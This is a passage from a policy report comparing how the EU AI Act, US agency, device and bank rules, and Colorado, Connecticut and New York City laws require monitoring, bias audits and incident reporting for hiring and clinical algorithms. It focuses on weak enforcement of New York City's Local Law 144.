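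The deadlines run from the day someone becomes aware of the incident, which can be long after the harm. If the hospital learned on 15 May that a benefits tool or device it used had seriously harmed a patient in January, the report would be due by 30 May. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so an unfinished investigation does not justify missing the deadline.

Most providers of hiring and benefits tools are allowed to assess their own compliance, and the Act does not require an independent audit of how a hiring tool has performed in use. Many medical devices, by contrast, need approval from an outside body, which also inspects the maker's quality system afterwards.

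### American rules for devices, agencies and banks

Makers of medical devices in the US must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 calendar days, or five working days if they must act urgently to protect public health. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the agency and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. The agency can order a recall of a dangerous device.

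These rules suit a pump that stops working better than a model that slowly gets worse. In the quarter when the readmission model missed 29 of group B's 90 returning patients, it would have missed about 18 even at its launch sensitivity. Until the investigators found the missing blood results, nobody could have identified which patients were the 11 additional misses, so there was no particular injury to report. The rules don't generally require anyone to compute a device's sensitivity on a schedule, overall or by group, although the agency can require studies of some devices. Some clinical software doesn't legally count as a device, including certain tools whose reasoning a doctor can check independently, so the hospital would need legal advice on whether its model is covered.

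Federal agencies have their own rules for the AI they use. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A readmission model at a Veterans Affairs hospital would probably qualify.

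The agency has to test such a system before use, assess its impact, keep monitoring it, and give people a way to appeal. Monitoring includes periodic human review to catch changes in the system, its data or the setting where staff use it. The memorandum lets the agency decide how often to do this review and does not list groups to compare. The impact assessment needs an independent review, but the reviewer can be a colleague who did not work on the system. An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the system, unless its own chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The people who decide whether to halt the system therefore work for the organisation that benefits from it. The hospital tried to avoid this problem by giving that power to its head of patient safety.

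Banks used to have the most demanding guidance on models. Guidance from 2011 recommended ongoing monitoring, validation by people who had not built the model, and a review of every model at least once a year. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal agencies that supervise banks replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional predictive models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

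The guidance also has little force. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the three agencies as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism." Examiners can therefore no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, even if it has stopped checking its credit model. A bank that uses a bad model can still break other laws, including those against discrimination in lending.

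### Colorado's retreat from yearly assessments

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which never took effect, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess the impact of those systems every year. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

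The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must keep records and tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. Someone who is turned down can correct wrong data and, in some cases, ask a person to reconsider. Many industries are exempt, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a US privacy organisation. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and individuals cannot sue under it.

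Connecticut made a similar choice. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a law there that takes effect in October 2027. It borrows from New York City's law but requires notices to applicants and employees instead of a bias audit. An employer accused of discrimination may offer its own bias testing as evidence, which gives employers some reason to test. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to notify employees, although the state has postponed the detailed rules for those notices.

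A notice can help an applicant challenge one decision. But neither the notice nor a person's review of a single rejection can show that the tool rejects group B's members more often than others, so someone still has to compute the rates for each group.

### The rules compared

The differences are clearest if the same questions are asked of each regime. These are the rules on measurement:

| Regime | Who must measure | How often | By group? | Outside auditor? |
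|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, with monitoring by the deployer | Throughout use, with no set interval | In the technical documentation; not stated for monitoring | For some products, including many medical devices |
| US medical devices | The maker, mainly by investigating failures and complaints | No general schedule | No general duty | No general duty |
| US federal agencies | The agency | Periodically | No set groups | No; a reviewer inside the agency is enough |
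| US bank guidance | The bank | Depends on the model's risk | No binding duty | No binding duty |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | No scheduled assessment | None set | No | No |
| New York City, hiring tools | The employer, through an auditor | Every year | Yes, by sex and by race or ethnicity | Yes |

And these are the rules on reporting and stopping:

| Regime | What must be reported, and when | Who can order a halt |
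|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, within 2, 10 or 15 days | A market surveillance authority |
| US medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days for makers; 10 working days for hospitals | The Food and Drug Administration |
| US federal agencies | A yearly list of AI uses | The agency itself |
| US bank guidance | No binding deadline | Bank regulators, under their general powers |
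| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notices to the people affected | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| New York City, hiring tools | A summary of the audit, online before the tool is used | A court, if the city sues over a missing audit or notice |

New York City is the only one of the six that requires both an outside auditor and a fixed set of figures by group every year. California's new laws on AI auditors mainly govern who may audit, so they do not change this.

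### How New York's bias audit works

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. An employer must get a yearly bias audit of its screening tool, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten working days before using it.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes each group's impact ratio from its selection rate. New York City's rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants. The tool selected 215 of 412 White men, the highest rate of any combination of sex and race or ethnicity, and 95 of 226 Black men:

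(95 / 226) / (215 / 412) = 0.81

The lowest ratio in the example belongs to Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 of 17:

(7 / 17) / (215 / 412) = 0.79

This is the only combination below 0.8, the US regulators' warning level. The evidence is weak, because selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data from the ratios, and these 17 women make up 0.7%. If the auditor excluded them, none of the published ratios would be below 0.8. The auditor would still have to justify the exclusion and publish the number of women and their selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

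Many tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and computes the share of each group above it. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 in each group score above the median:

0.50 / 0.50 = 1.00

The audit looks perfect. But if the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 16 of them are from group A, the ratio for interviews is:

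0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25

The median calculation would not reveal this. The rule sets only a minimum, so an auditor may add other calculations, and should at least repeat this one using the employer's actual cut-off score instead of the median.

### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so a tool could reject most applicants over 60 or most applicants with a disability and still produce good ratios. While the city was drafting the rule, the research institute Data & Society submitted a comment, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, arguing that the city should treat these categories as a minimum and add to them over time. The final rule kept the same categories.

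Audits report only the total number of applicants who did not state their sex or ethnicity. The city's guidance forbids auditors from inferring the missing information. If an employer has too little data, the auditor may use other employers' records or test data. The city has not set a standard for test data or defined how much data is enough.

The guidance also lets employers that hire for different jobs pool their records in one audit. The Stanford-led hiring study found that such pooling can hide poor ratios in particular jobs.

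The law does not address model updates. If a vendor replaces the model a week after the audit, neither the law nor the rule explicitly requires the employer to get a new audit before the year is over. To close this gap, a city could borrow the re-audit triggers in the hospital's calendar.

According to the city's guidance, Local Law 144 requires no specific action in response to an audit. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.40 can post the figure and keep using the tool without violating that law, although using it without an audit would violate it.

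Other laws may still require the employer to act. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes separate liability for New York employers whose AI tools have a discriminatory impact, unless they can show that the tool is job-related and necessary and that no less discriminatory practice would work. Federal law has a similar principle, but enforcement is less certain than it was. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, accuses the Trump administration of attacking that principle.

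This creates an awkward incentive. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has given rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. One that publishes nothing risks a fine, but only if the city finds out that it used a tool. The maximum for using an unaudited tool for 30 days is $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each later one:

500 + 29 × 1,500 = $44,000

A large employer might well consider that a smaller risk than the lawsuit.

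### Few employers published an audit

Researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports checked what employers had done in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, much as job applicants would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

An employer needs an audit only if it uses a covered tool, and employers decide for themselves whether they do, so the study does not show that the 95% without a report broke the law. The 18 reports would mean that 6% complied with the audit requirement if 300 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 90% if only 20 did. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this problem, because someone who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

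The rule defines covered tools narrowly, so employers have ample grounds to argue that theirs are exempt. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement. If an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, an interview 40% and work experience 20%, the score doesn't outweigh every other criterion. The employer could then argue that it needs no audit, even if a low score is enough in practice to get an applicant rejected. Data & Society warned about this during the drafting, predicting that most job seekers scored by an algorithm would have no protection. The institute later helped to run the compliance study, so it was testing a law it had already criticised, but others can easily check the counts of posted documents.

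The documents also did little for applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use them. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that by September 2024 about 25 companies had produced audits and the city had taken no enforcement action. It also describes employers that had stopped using AI hiring tools because of the law. Whether that helped applicants depends on how those employers choose people now, and no one is required to audit those methods.

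### The Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a report on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

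The department relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public helpline, posing as applicants with complaints about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

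The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and what the companies had posted. The department had a written procedure for such reviews and could call on technical experts in another city office, but it had used neither.

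These 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample is also unusual because all of the companies had at least tried to comply. They came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. The comparison shows that the city's reviewers missed likely faults in the audits they read. It does not cover employers that should have posted an audit and did not, which may be the larger group.

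The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is a weak defence, since an agency that seldom looks for violations will have little evidence of them. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, stricter reviews of posted audits and more use of the city's technical experts.

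The changes the department refused matter more than those it accepted. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. The accepted changes should help the department handle the cases that reach it, but it will still have no way to find violations that no one reports.

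The department has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their hiring tools now. Law firms gain business from such warnings, but the research division could do the searching that the department had said it could not afford. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

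### Why the record is weak

Most of the missing audits are probably missing because employers can decide whether the law applies to them. An employer can easily decide that a tool carries slightly less weight than an interview, and nobody outside the company can see that decision. Better enforcement alone would not solve this, because an employer can be correct that its tool falls outside the rule.

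Colorado and Connecticut face the same difficulty. Colorado's law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, and Connecticut's covers those whose output is a "substantial factor" in one. Both phrases are broader than New York's rule, but employers will still be the first to judge whether a tool is covered. The AI Act offers a partial remedy. As adopted, it requires providers to document their reasons when they decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, so that an authority can ask to see them. New York could similarly require every employer that uses software to screen applicants to publish a short statement naming the tool and explaining why it needs no audit. Anyone who found no audit would then at least find an explanation, and the city could check a random sample.

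The city did not find out because it relied on complaints. Its guidance asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either. Failing to notify applicants therefore makes that violation less likely to be reported. Fixing the helpline would help the few applicants who do suspect something, but it would not solve this problem.

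Enforcement in Colorado is a concern because only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so rejected applicants who suspect discrimination cannot sue under it. The incident reports required by the AI Act and the American device rules also depend on somebody noticing a problem, usually the company that made the system or the hospital that used it. These reports should work well for sudden, obvious harm, but to catch a slow decline in performance for one group, an authority would have to request the monitoring data before anyone reported an incident. It could do this every year for a small random sample of systems, which would give every provider a reason to keep its data in order.

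Missing data is a poorer explanation for the lack of audits, because an employer with no information on its applicants' ethnicity can still comply by using other employers' records or test data. But it may explain why the existing audits are weak. An auditor who can use only the 40% of applicants who stated their race, as in the hiring study, may get results that don't represent all applicants. A law that requires results by group should therefore also provide a lawful way to collect the group data, for instance through a statistics office that returns only totals. Otherwise, the audits will contain either no figures by group or figures from test data that may not resemble the real applicants.

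A more generous reading of New York's record is that few employers use covered tools and most of those employers comply. The available counts cannot rule this out, but it fits poorly with the Comptroller's results, which showed at least 17 potential violations even among companies that had published audits. The city could test this reading at modest cost by choosing 100 large employers at random and using the commissioner's subpoena power to ask each which software it uses to screen applicants and how much weight it gives the output.
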